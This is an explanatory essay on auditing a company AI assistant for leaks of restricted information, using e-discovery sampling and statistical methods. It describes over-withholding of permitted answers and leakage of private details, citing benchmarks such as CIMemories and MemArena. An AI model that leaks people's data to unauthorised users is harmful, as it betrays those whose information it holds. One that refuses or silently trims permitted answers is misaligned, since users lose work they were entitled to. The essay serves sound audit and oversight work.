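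Poor search can also make an assistant look better at withholding than it is. *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulated the conversations of 50 people over 15 days and tested, among other things, whether personal assistants would keep one person's information from another. The model leaked heavily when given exactly the relevant evidence, but the ordinary search systems tested mostly failed to find the protected fact. An assistant that uses such a system may have high withholding recall because it can't find the bonus memo, and a better search engine could make it leak more.

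The auditor can check for this by sending the same query from two accounts. If the personnel manager gets the bonus figures and the sales analyst doesn't, the assistant can find the memo and is treating the two people differently. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, uses similar scoring. An agent passes a pair of runs only if it does no harm when it lacks authority and completes the work without harm when it has authority, so an agent that refuses everything or releases everything would fail.

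Over-withholding also needs a definition. CredLeakBench counts any legitimate run that the agent didn't complete, whether or not it refused. DEPUTYBENCH separately measures runs in which the agent explicitly refused, withheld or deferred. The broader count is better for a company assistant, because a personnel manager who gets a plausible answer with the memo silently missing is worse off than one who gets a refusal and so knows to look elsewhere.

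### One document, many queries

In a production, each privileged document normally goes through the screen once. If the screen misses 3% of them, that 3% reaches the other side. An assistant has to protect the same document every time somebody asks a question that the document would help answer.

Suppose people without access ask about the bonus memo 50 times, and each time the assistant has a 3% chance of leaking it, whatever happened before. It holds the memo back on any one occasion with probability 0.97, and on all 50 with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. So the chance that the memo leaks at least once is 78%. In general, with a miss probability of *p* and *n* independent queries:

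probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 3% per query, the chance passes one half at the 23rd query and 95% at the 99th. Withholding recall is 97% throughout.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to a related risk, that a model will reproduce text it memorised in training. The usual test prompts the model once, with the model choosing the most likely next token (roughly, a word) at every step. In one of the paper's examples, this test produced different text, so it recorded no extraction. With the random sampling that many live products use, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage on each attempt, so a user would need about six attempts on average. An auditor who asks about each restricted document only once could underestimate the risk in the same way.

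The 78% figure holds only if queries leak independently, and for an assistant they often won't. Suppose the company's 4,000 restricted-source queries concern 80 documents, with 50 queries about each. If every query has its own 3% chance of a leak, about 63 of the 80 documents will leak at least once. If all the leaks instead come from wrong access lists, a document with a wrong list leaks every time and the others never do, so the 120 leaks come from only two or three documents. Recall and the leak rate are the same in both cases, but correcting a few access lists would stop the leaks only in the second.

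Real assistants probably fall somewhere in between, and *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. The researchers gave models invented profiles of ten people, with an average of 147 personal details each, and asked them to write messages to recipients such as a financial adviser or a doctor. Many details were appropriate for one recipient but not another. After one task, OpenAI's GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details to someone who shouldn't have had them. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times.

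Five runs would have raised the figure from 9.6% to about 40% if every detail had been equally likely to leak, and left it at 9.6% if the model had leaked the same details each time. The actual 25.1% suggests that some details leak easily and others hardly ever do, but that which ones leak in a given run also depends a good deal on chance. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and leaks do not have to accumulate this way. On the same benchmark, *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model without extra privacy training had leaked about 26% of the details after 48 tasks, while a new training method kept the figure below 5%.

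Dependence can also make leaks more likely than the formula predicts. An employee who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, and someone who learns from each reply, like the attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiment, is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first. A company should therefore report both how many answers leaked information and how many different documents leaked, and note when several leaks came from one person's repeated attempts.

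### Who needs which measure

A security officer who is choosing between two assistants, or checking whether a new setting helped, should look mainly at withholding recall, because it doesn't depend on how many sensitive questions people ask. If a rumour of layoffs doubles the restricted-source queries to 8,000 and recall stays at 97%, there will be 240 leaks and the leak rate will double, though the assistant is no worse than before. The number of leaks still matters because someone has to investigate those that are noticed, and 120 leaks a month is about four a day.

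Company-wide figures are less useful to the head of personnel, who owns the pay files and needs to know how often the assistant protects those particular files and whether any of them has leaked. For a memo that people ask about constantly, the chance of at least one leak is more informative than the chance per query. The owner might reasonably keep such a file out of the assistant's index, even if overall recall is high.

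Users mostly notice over-withholding. At the example company, the assistant wrongly refuses or trims one permitted answer in a hundred. Its precision is 66%, so about one in three of the answers it refuses or trims should have been given in full. Users who learn this may stop believing refusals and start rephrasing their questions, or ask a colleague to send them the file. For someone reading a released answer, the relevant figure is elusion, the share of released answers that contain a leak. It is about one in 1,600, so an auditor who samples released answers at random will find a leak in only about one of every 1,600.

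### Counting by severity

All of these measures count a leaked project name the same as a leaked medical record. Oard and Webber make the same criticism of relevance scores. Low recall is less worrying if the search found all the important documents, and high recall may not be enough if it missed a crucial one. In some TREC exercises, assessors separated highly relevant documents from merely relevant ones. Some found this easy and others found it hard, so a company that grades its leaks by severity should expect some disagreement too.

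The grades can be simple. DEPUTYBENCH separates unauthorised actions in which the agent only read something from those in which it changed, exported, sent or disclosed something. For an assistant that can do harm only by disclosing information, the grade would have to depend on what it revealed and to whom. The owner could set the grade for each type of material before seeing any leaks.

The company should then calculate recall within each grade. Suppose 100 of its 4,000 restricted-source queries concern pay or health records, and 20 of the 120 leaks come from these. Recall is then 80% for pay and health records and 97.4% for everything else, a difference that is almost invisible in the overall figure of 97%.

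Combining leaks into a single weighted score instead would require someone to decide how many project names equal one medical record, and few readers would know what was decided. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the memory systems of AI agents, reports privacy, security and performance side by side so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another. Counting leaks by grade prevents the same problem. If the company has 60 leaks next month and 40 of them involve pay or health records, its leak rate will have halved while its most serious leaks have doubled.

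## Which answers to examine

An auditor who reads the example company's released answers at random will rarely find a leak, and even a large sample can miss a whole class of leaks if it is drawn from the wrong set of answers. Lawyers checking a document review face the same two problems and have tried several ways of choosing which documents to read.

### Control sets

A control set is a random sample of documents that a senior lawyer labels before the review software starts work. The team excludes these documents from the training examples and uses them to score the software as it learns. Ahmadia and colleagues associate control sets with the first generation of TAR, in which training and review are separate stages.

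The lawyers can reuse the set each time they adjust the software. But it becomes outdated if new kinds of documents arrive or the lawyers change their view of what is relevant. If they repeatedly tune the software against the same documents, it will score higher on those than on new ones. The scores also don't count mistakes that human reviewers make later.

For an assistant, the equivalent is a fixed list of questions, each paired with a test user and a ruling on what that user may learn. The company can rerun the list whenever it changes the model or the permission filter, which is a good way to catch a bad update. But the list gives a poor estimate of the leak rate, because developers will fix the failures on it, and the assistant may eventually pass the whole list while still leaking on other questions.

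### Why an elusion sample alone can overstate recall

An elusion sample is a random sample of the discard pile. In many current reviews, the software keeps sending reviewers the documents it ranks highest, learns from their verdicts, and stops when few relevant ones turn up. This leaves three piles: documents reviewers marked responsive, documents they rejected, and documents nobody read. According to ACEDS, lawyers often sample only the unread pile. They use the sample to estimate how many responsive documents that pile contains, then calculate recall as if the reviewers had made no mistakes with the other two.

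The hypothetical review in which recall fell from 76% to 37% shows how much this can matter. It has five million documents.

| | Marked responsive | Rejected by reviewers | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, recall is 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the 300,000 responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. Correcting only for the 25,000 documents wrongly marked responsive would lower recall to 74%.

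Something similar happened in a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS. An elusion sample contained no responsive documents, so the software reported 100% recall. When an expert labelled a random sample of the whole collection, recall came out at 64%. Contract reviewers had rejected responsive documents, so these never entered the pile the software sampled. ACEDS also describes a 2024 comparison by Grossman, Cormack and others, in which elusion-based estimates overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In the worst, the elusion-based estimate was 91% and the fuller one was 55%.

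These sources are not neutral. The ACEDS article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs in lawsuits that involved disputes over sampling, and Grossman and Cormack favour one of the methods they compared. But their explanation is sound, because a sample of unread documents cannot contain a document that someone read and misjudged.

### Sampling everything

Redgrave's 64% came from a direct sample, drawn at random from the whole collection. An expert labels the sampled documents, and recall is the share of the responsive ones that the review found. A direct sample can pick up any kind of miss, whether the software or a person made it. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods.

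Direct samples are a poor way to measure how often rare things happen. Grossman and Cormack give the example of cancer diagnoses in Canada, which average 617 a day in a population of about 38 million. If a pollster asked 2,400 Canadians whether they had been diagnosed with cancer that day, probably none would say yes, and the pollster would learn very little about the true number.

For an assistant, a direct sample would come from all queries, whether the assistant withheld or released the answer. At the example company, a direct sample of 4,000 queries would include about 80 restricted-source queries, enough for a rough estimate of prevalence, but only two or three leaks.

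### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A combined sample draws from each pile separately, at different rates. The standard example is the validation protocol that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered in 2018 in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case against chicken producers. Maura Grossman was the special master, an outside expert the court appoints to handle technical disputes. The protocol starts once a party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents it has to hand over.

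1. The party divides its collection into documents identified as responsive, documents that a human reviewer rejected, and documents that TAR excluded from human review. Privileged documents stay in the responsive pile, and an attachment belongs there only if it is responsive in its own right.
2. The party draws 500 documents at random from the responsive pile, 500 from the rejected pile and 2,000 from the excluded pile. If it didn't use TAR, it draws 500 responsive and 2,500 rejected documents.
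3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer codes each one without knowing which pile it came from.
4. For each pile, the party multiplies the number of documents by the share of the sample that the lawyer found responsive. Estimated recall is the result for the responsive pile divided by the total for all the piles.
5. The party gives the other side the recall estimate, a table of all 3,000 documents with the lawyer's coding, and copies of any responsive documents it had missed, apart from privileged ones.
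6. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected or excluded pile still holds many responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the party repeats the validation as needed. The special master settles disagreements.

The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but no figure is decisive, because the importance of the missed documents also matters. ACEDS reports that judges in two later cases, one over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and the other over insulin prices, required the same design after a defendant had proposed only an elusion sample.

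Grossman and Cormack have since published a model version that samples 400 documents from the responsive pile, 400 from those that reviewers rejected and 1,600 from those that TAR excluded. They expect perhaps 70% of the documents in the responsive pile to be truly responsive, perhaps 10% of the rejected ones and very few of the excluded ones. The excluded pile gets the largest sample because a small one would probably contain no responsive documents.

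If a keyword search removed documents before the review began, their version also adds 1,600 of those. The Broiler Chicken protocol doesn't cover them, since it assumes someone has already established that the collection is complete. Leaving them out can seriously overstate recall. In an example from ACEDS, a keyword search finds 50% of the responsive documents and TAR finds 70% of those, so the whole process finds 35%. A sample drawn only from the documents the search kept would put recall at 70%.

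In e-discovery, a responsive document must pass every stage to reach the opposing party, so each stage lowers recall. An assistant leaks restricted material only when all its controls miss it, so adding a control can reduce leaks. If the permission filter misses 10% of restricted-source queries and an output check misses 30% of the ones the filter missed, only 3% of restricted-source queries end in a leak. An auditor who tested the filter alone would report more than three times the true leak rate. The right thing to sample is therefore the answer as the user received it.

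The protocol estimates how many responsive documents the party found. The lawyer also marks which of those are privileged, but the order doesn't use the marks to estimate how many privileged documents the party disclosed by mistake. An audit of an assistant can use the same design to count leaks. The piles become answers that the assistant withheld, released answers that a check flagged as suspicious, and released answers that the check did not flag.

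### Logs of real use

An auditor also needs a list of answers to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The results apply only to the answers on that list. The log of real exchanges is the natural frame for measuring how often an assistant leaks in daily use. It shows what employees asked over a given period, in their own words and with the permissions they actually had, including access left over from previous roles.

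The log can't show what the assistant would have said about files nobody asked about. It may also be unrepresentative of other months. If the company announces bonuses in December, a June log may contain few questions about them.

The log may be incomplete, because Copilot's users can delete their chat history. An employee who has just read a colleague's salary may have a reason to delete it, so deletion could remove leaks more often than harmless answers. An entry that records only that a query took place isn't enough to judge whether the answer leaked. The log also needs the full text, the account that asked, the time, the files retrieved and anything the filter removed.

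A company can test its log by sending, for example, 300 harmless queries through each app in which employees use the assistant and checking the log for them. If only 285 of an app's queries appear in full, the log is losing about 5% of that app's traffic. This test won't reveal what users delete, so the company also needs a second count that users can't alter, such as the number of queries on the model provider's bill. The Broiler Chicken order requires parties to disclose any files they could not open. An audit could likewise report how many exchanges were missing or unreadable.

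### Scripted queries

The auditor can also write the questions. The company sets up a test account for each role, such as sales analyst or warehouse manager, and runs the questions under each account. Every question can be a restricted-source query, so 1,000 questions give 1,000 chances of a leak, whereas 1,000 queries from the example company's log would give about 20. These questions can also cover files that nobody has asked about yet, and the company can run them before employees get the assistant.

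The measured leak rate applies only to the questions in the script, so the auditor has to decide what those questions should represent. One reasonable approach is to draw pairs of role and restricted file at random and write a question for each. But this gives a file that people ask about every day the same weight as one that nobody has opened for years, and the auditor may phrase questions differently from employees.

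Test accounts are also tidier than real ones. A new sales-analyst account won't have the group memberships that a real analyst kept after moving from the personnel department, so the script will miss leaks that depend on those memberships. The auditor can reduce this problem by copying the permissions of randomly chosen employees to the test accounts.

Scripted queries measure withholding recall. To convert this into a leak rate, the auditor also needs to determine from the log how common restricted-source queries are. The resulting rate is less reliable the more the scripted questions differ from the sensitive questions employees really ask.

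### Planted documents

An auditor can also plant documents containing invented facts, such as the price of a product that doesn't exist, and see whether those facts reach people who aren't allowed to open the documents. The administrator who asked Copilot about the made-up "Project Bunny" ran a small test like this. If the invented price appears in an answer, the auditor can be fairly sure it came from the planted document, because the assistant is unlikely to have guessed it or found it in a file the user is allowed to open. Software can search every answer for the product's name, so the auditor doesn't need to sample.

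If the auditor plants a document in an existing folder, with that folder's permissions, the test can reveal that too many people have access. If the auditor gives the document a new and correct access list, the test shows only whether the filter obeys correct lists, and the company could pass even if half its real lists were wrong.

Employees will rarely ask about a product that doesn't exist, so planted documents about one usually need scripted queries, and the results can't give a leak rate for ordinary use. Searching the answers for the product's name will also miss any answer that gives its price without naming it. The invented facts should be dull, because employees who found a fake layoffs plan might believe it, even though it would test the right kind of leak.

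A company can use all three frames, but adding their results together, such as ten leaks in a script and two in a log sample, would not give a meaningful rate. Deliberate attacks are another population, which random samples of ordinary use do not measure.

### Sampling the unflagged pile thinly

Only the log can directly show the leak rate in ordinary use, but leaks are rare in the log. The organisers of TREC's 2010 Legal Track had a similar problem with privileged emails, so they divided the collection before sampling it.

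The participating teams had searched the collection and submitted lists of the messages they thought were privileged. Cormack and colleagues grouped the messages by which submissions had flagged them. Each group was a stratum, a part of the population that is sampled separately at its own rate. Five submissions allow 32 combinations, and by far the largest stratum held the messages that none of the five had flagged.

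The organisers sampled 3,491 of the 57,216 messages that at least one submission had flagged, or about one in 16. They sampled only 3,275 of the 398,233 unflagged messages, or about one in 122, and 44 of those sampled were privileged.

To estimate a total from such an uneven sample, each sampled item has to stand for the items that the sample left out. An unflagged message had one chance in 122 of selection, so it counts as 122 messages. This is called inverse-probability weighting, because the weight is one divided by the probability of selection:

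estimated total = sum over strata of (items found in the sample × stratum size ÷ sample size)

The 44 messages therefore represent about 5,350 privileged messages in the pile that nobody had flagged. That is 27% of the 20,176 that the organisers estimated were in the whole collection, although only about 1.3% of the pile was privileged. Without the weights, the sample would also have greatly overstated how common privileged messages were. About 14% of the sampled messages were privileged, compared with an estimated 4.4% of the collection, because the organisers deliberately sampled more heavily where they expected to find privileged messages.

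This works even if the flags are inaccurate. If every item has a known chance of selection, the weights correct for the uneven rates, and poor flags only make the sample less efficient. The method fails if a stratum has no sample at all, because whatever is in it will count as zero. The weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. One wrong verdict on an unflagged email changed the estimate by about 122 messages.

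If a company's check scores each answer, the company can use more than two strata. In another TREC task that year, the organisers had assessors review every document that any system ranked in its top 100. They sampled about one in 14 of the next group, one in 130 of the group after that, and one in 1,100 of the rest.

### The example company's sample

Suppose the example company runs a similarity check on its 194,160 released answers. Software compares each answer with every file the person who asked is not allowed to see, and flags the answer if its meaning is close to anything in those files. It flags 5,000 answers, and the auditor samples 1,000 of these and 3,000 of the rest.

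| | Answers | Sampled | Leaks found | Weight | Estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 5,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 5 | 110 |
| **Unflagged** | 189,160 | 3,000 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| **Total** | 194,160 | 4,000 | 22 | | 110 |

The estimate is 110 leaks, or a leak rate of 0.055%. The true number is 120, which a real company would not know. A simple random sample of 4,000 released answers takes about the same amount of reading but would contain only about 2.5 leaks on average. Each leak in the sample would count as about 49 leaks in the estimate, so the estimate would be 97 if the sample contained two leaks and 146 if it contained three.

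The weakest part of the company's estimate is the finding of zero leaks in the sample of 3,000 unflagged answers. A single leak there would have raised the estimated total by 63, to 173. Finding none suggests that leaks are rare among unflagged answers, but it doesn't show that there are none, and how rare it suggests they are depends on the sample size. An auditor who sampled only the unflagged answers would have found no leaks and might have reported 100% recall, as the software did in the Redgrave study, even though there were about 110 leaks among the flagged answers.

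Any leaks that the check misses will be in the thinly sampled pile. A vague approximation, or a refusal that confirms a file exists, may not be close enough in meaning for the software to flag it. Overshared files are a bigger worry. If the software relies on the access lists to decide which files are restricted, it won't compare Brenda's answer with the restructuring plan, because the list allows her to open it. The company should therefore have the software also check answers against files that their owners consider sensitive, regardless of who has access.

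To estimate withholding recall, the auditor also needs a sample of the 5,840 answers that the assistant withheld. Suppose the auditor reads 500 and finds that the assistant was right to withhold 332 of them. That implies about 3,880 correctly withheld answers among the 5,840, so recall is 3,880 ÷ (3,880 + 110), or about 97%. The audit then has all the parts of the Broiler Chicken design and requires reading 4,500 answers in total.

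Grossman and Cormack also recommend searching the discard pile for the kinds of important documents that a review might have missed. They compare this to the way accountants choose items for an audit, and they consider it especially useful when such documents are rare. The company's auditor could search the released answers for "severance" or "diagnosis" and read the results. Any leaks found this way need fixing, but they don't belong in the estimate of 110, because the auditor didn't choose those answers at random.

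## How large a sample is needed

The example company's auditor found no leaks in a sample of 3,000 of the 189,160 unflagged answers. That result sets an upper bound on how many of the unflagged answers leak, and a larger sample with no leaks would lower that bound.

### The rule of three

Suppose one unflagged answer in 1,000 leaks. Each answer the auditor draws then has a 99.9% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 3,000 are clean is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If leaks were more common, a clean sample would be even less likely. An auditor who finds no leaks in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged answers, or about 189, leak.

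For a clean sample of *n* answers, the general formula is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this approximation, the rule of three, for discard piles. Elusion is probably below 2% if a sample of 150 documents is clean, and below 1% if a sample of 300 is clean.

Clopper-Pearson limits extend this reasoning to samples that contain some leaks. The upper limit is the leak rate at which the observed number of leaks or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would. Of the 1,000 flagged answers the auditor read, 22 leaked, so the 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 3.3%. An auditor who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, as the rule of three does. With 2.5% on each side, the upper limit after a sample with no leaks is about 3.7 ÷ *n*.

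Statisticians call these limits exact because they come directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. The more common shortcut, the Wald interval, assumes that estimates follow a bell curve and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For a sample with no leaks, it gives zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that the auditor has proved there are no leaks. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with a true rate of 0.1% and a sample of 600, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time. The coverage is this low because more than half of such samples contain no events.

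### Why 385 is the wrong number

Lawyers often use samples of about 385 documents. The figure comes from the Wald formula for estimating a proportion to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, assuming the proportion is near one half:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2

A margin of five percentage points is too wide to measure a leak rate of 0.06%. If the auditor drew 385 of the company's 200,000 answers at random, counting refusals as answers, the sample would contain no leaks about 79% of the time. In that case, the ceiling would be 0.78%, or about 1,550 leaks a month, when the true number is 120.

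McGrath and Burke recommend a margin of error between 10% and 50% of the rate. Their simplest formula requires about 40,000 answers to estimate a leak rate of 0.06% to within 40% of its value (0.036% to 0.084%). In their tables, Clopper-Pearson limits require a sample about 40% larger.

The figure of 385 makes more sense for recall, but lawyers often apply it to the wrong count. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that the sample must contain 385 responsive documents, not 385 documents in all. Restricted-source queries are 2% of the example company's traffic, so the auditor would have to draw about 19,250 queries from the log to get 385 of them. In a study of generative AI discussed in Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR*, an expert reviewed 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive, so any recall figure from that sample is based on only 73 documents. If a review had caught 66 of them, its recall would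 be 90%, with an interval from about 81% to 96%.

Scripted queries avoid the problem because every one can be a restricted-source query. Suppose the auditor runs 385 and the assistant leaks on 12. Withholding recall is then 96.9%, with an interval from about 94.6% to 98.4%. That interval is less than four percentage points wide, but it corresponds to a miss rate of 1.6% to 5.4%, and an assistant at the top of that range leaks more than three times as often as one at the bottom.

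### Recall from a handful of misses

The same elusion sample can support very different claims about recall. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* compares two hypothetical reviews, each with 100,000 unread documents. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains five responsive ones, so each review probably missed between 400 and 3,000. The first review found 30,000 responsive documents, which puts its recall between 91% and 99%. The second found 4,000, which puts its recall between 57% and 91%.

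ACEDS suggests starting with the recall one wants to show and working out how many misses it allows. For the second review to have at least 75% recall, it can have missed at most 1,333 documents, or 1.33% of the unread pile. Finding no more than seven responsive documents in a sample of 1,078 would show that. The example company can do the same for withholding recall. If it takes its 3,880 correctly withheld answers as known, recall of at least 95% allows at most about 204 leaks. That is almost the same target as a leak rate below 0.1%, which allows fewer than 200.

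The recall interval of 41% to 83% that Ahmadia and colleagues report also comes from a sample with only ten misses. Their collection has 500,000 documents, and an early random sample put prevalence at about 2%, or 10,000 responsive documents. The review marked 8,500 documents as responsive and discarded the other 491,500. In a sample of 1,500 discarded documents, ten were responsive, an elusion of 0.67% with an interval from about 0.35% to 1.2%. Across all the discarded documents, that is about 3,290 missed documents, with a range from 1,720 to 5,900. Dividing these counts by 10,000 and subtracting from one gives a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

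This calculation treats prevalence as known, although it is also an estimate from a sample. If that first sample had contained 30 responsive documents out of 1,500, the true total could easily be from about 6,700 to 14,200. Accounting for this uncertainty would make the recall interval even wider.

It is better to sample the 8,500 documents marked responsive as well. If that sample confirmed that about 6,700 of them were responsive, recall would be 6,700 divided by the sum of 6,700 and the number missed. With the same ten misses, the limits on recall would then be about 53% and 80%. Even a modest sample of the documents marked responsive gives a good estimate, because most of them are responsive.

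### Plans for showing a leak rate below 0.1%

Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that its assistant leaks in fewer than one answer in 1,000. The auditor draws a random sample of answers from all queries, including refusals, and decides in advance how many leaks the sample may contain for the assistant to pass. The exact confidence limits then determine the sample size.

| Leaks allowed | Answers to read | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.06% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% |
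|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 22% | 75% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 32% | 93% |
| 22 | about 31,400 | 80% | nearly 100% |

An assistant that leaks in exactly 0.1% of answers has about a 5% chance of passing any of these tests. The tests differ in how often better assistants pass. The example company's assistant, with a true leak rate of 0.06%, should pass, but it would fail the zero-leak test about five times in six. Even an assistant with a third of that rate, 0.02%, would fail it almost half the time.

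The zero-leak plan requires the least reading, and its result is easy to explain. It suits an assistant that almost never leaks. If the assistant is only somewhat better than the target, the company needs to read far more answers. The last plan in the table would take about 1,250 hours at 25 answers an hour, the pace of document reviewers in one research exercise. The zero-leak plan is also sensitive to wrong verdicts, because a single harmless answer marked as a leak fails the assistant.

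### Limits for the example company

The auditor has sampled 1,000 flagged answers and 3,000 unflagged ones, and estimated that there are 110 leaks. A simple way to set an upper limit on the total is to split the 5% chance of error equally between the two strata, then add their upper limits.

| | Leaks in sample | Upper limit on rate | Estimated leaks | Upper limit on leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
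| **Flagged** | 22 of 1,000 | 3.3% | 110 | 166 |
| **Unflagged** | 0 of 3,000 | 0.12% | 0 | 232 |
| **Total** | | | 110 | 398 |

The company can say with 95% confidence that its assistant leaked at most about 398 times that month, a leak rate of 0.2%. If the assistant correctly withheld exactly 3,880 answers, its withholding recall is at least 3,880 ÷ (3,880 + 398), or about 91%. But the 3,880 is an estimate from a sample of 500 withheld answers, and the true number could be as low as about 3,600. Recall would then be at least about 90%, with slightly less than 95% confidence.

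Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, where the auditor found no leaks. The upper bound is 288 leaks above the estimate, and the unflagged answers account for 232 of those.

Adding the two upper limits is safe but gives a higher ceiling than necessary, because it assumes that both samples happened to contain unusually few leaks. A simple random sample of 4,000 released answers would probably have contained two or three leaks, giving a ceiling of about 305 or 376, lower than the stratified sample's 398. But the stratified sample gives a better lower limit. It shows that there were probably at least 69 leaks, whereas a simple sample with two leaks would show only that there were probably at least 12. The stratified sample is therefore better for estimating the number of leaks, but this particular version is no better for showing that the number is small.

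The company could get a lower ceiling by reading all 5,000 flagged answers, which would leave no sampling uncertainty in that stratum. If they contained 110 leaks, finding no leaks in a sample of about 6,300 unflagged answers would put the ceiling at 90 for the remaining leaks and 200 for the total, or 0.1% of queries. If ten of the 120 true leaks were unflagged, the sample would contain no leaks about 71% of the time. This plan requires reading about 11,300 answers, compared with 31,400 for a simple random sample that passes 80% of the time.

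### Testing until the result is good

All these limits assume that the auditor chose the sample size and passing score beforehand and ran the test once. Suppose an assistant leaks in exactly 0.1% of answers. It fails the zero-leak test, the developers make a change that has no effect on leaks, and the company tests again with a fresh sample. Each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so over ten tests the chance of at least one pass is 40%. If the company reports only the last test, readers will think the result is much stronger than it is.

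Extending a failed test causes the same problem. An auditor who finds one leak in the first 2,995 answers might continue to 4,740 and use the one-leak plan. Allowing this raises the chance of a wrong pass from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) found this problem in many of the rules lawyers use to decide when to stop a review. Under one common rule, the team estimates recall after every batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target. The team is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up, so true recall falls short on average. In a version known as accept on zero, the team samples the unread documents and stops if none in the sample is responsive. Otherwise, it resumes the review and samples again later.

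Their remedy is to fix the stopping point before the review starts. The team first draws a random sample that contains a known number of relevant documents, such as 50. It then conducts the review without using the sample and notes each of the 50 it finds. To have 95% confidence of at least 80% recall, the team must continue until it has found 45 of them. Under the usual rule, it would stop at 40, which is 80% of the 50. The higher number allows for random variation in the sample.

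| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The team can check its progress as often as it likes, because checking does not change when it has to stop. A larger sample lets the team stop closer to the real target, and Lewis and colleagues found that this usually saves more reading than the sample adds.

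An assistant doesn't work through a fixed list of documents, so this rule doesn't transfer directly. But the company can apply the same principle by deciding in advance how many tests it will run and dividing the 5% among them. With ten tests, each may have a 0.5% chance of a wrong pass, so the zero-leak plan requires about 5,300 fresh answers per test instead of 2,995. The company should also publish the tests that the assistant failed.

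### When queries are not independent

The limits also assume that each answer gives new information. Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 scripted queries about 50 restricted files, 20 for each file, and finds no leaks. The rule of three puts the miss rate below 0.3%. But if leaks come mainly from wrong access lists, the 20 queries about one file will nearly always have the same result. The auditor has in effect tested 50 files, so a clean result shows only that fewer than about 6% of such files have a faulty list.

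Most cases lie between complete independence and complete repetition. Survey statisticians use a formula from Leslie Kish, the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of queries in a cluster, such as the queries about one file. The correlation ρ measures how similar results within a cluster are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent queries that would carry about the same information. With 20 queries per file and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 1,000 queries are equivalent to about 95 independent ones.

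The effect is large in real tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the questions gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions. On a test that asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Miller also warns against treating several answers to the same question as independent, which matters for an auditor who runs each scripted query five times.

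The exact limits are valid for the month if the auditor draws individual answers at random from the whole month's log, even if all 120 leaks concern two files. Clustering becomes a problem when the auditor draws whole conversations, or selects some employees and reads everything they asked. Suppose 300 employees supply ten answers each and the correlation between answers from the same employee is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so 3,000 clean answers give about as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. A clean sample contains no leaks from which to estimate the correlation, so the auditor has to assume a value.

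Clustering also affects predictions. If two badly configured files caused all of a month's leaks, the next month's total will depend on whether people ask about those files again and whether another file has the same fault. Reading more answers from the first month would do little to predict either. Scripted tests work better with more files and fewer queries about each, because an auditor learns much more about access lists from 1,000 queries about 1,000 different files than from 1,000 queries about 50.

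### Estimating rare failures of language models

AI researchers have recently begun to study failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that because people use these models so much, behaviour that developers never saw is likely to become prominent after release.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper-Pearson limits to the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. When sampling produced no harmful replies, the lower limit was zero, so it couldn't show whether the model could produce one. The paper therefore develops a second method, which searches for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities, using the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The sum includes only the harmful replies the search has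 found, so it is a lower limit on the true probability and can't show that harmful replies are rare.

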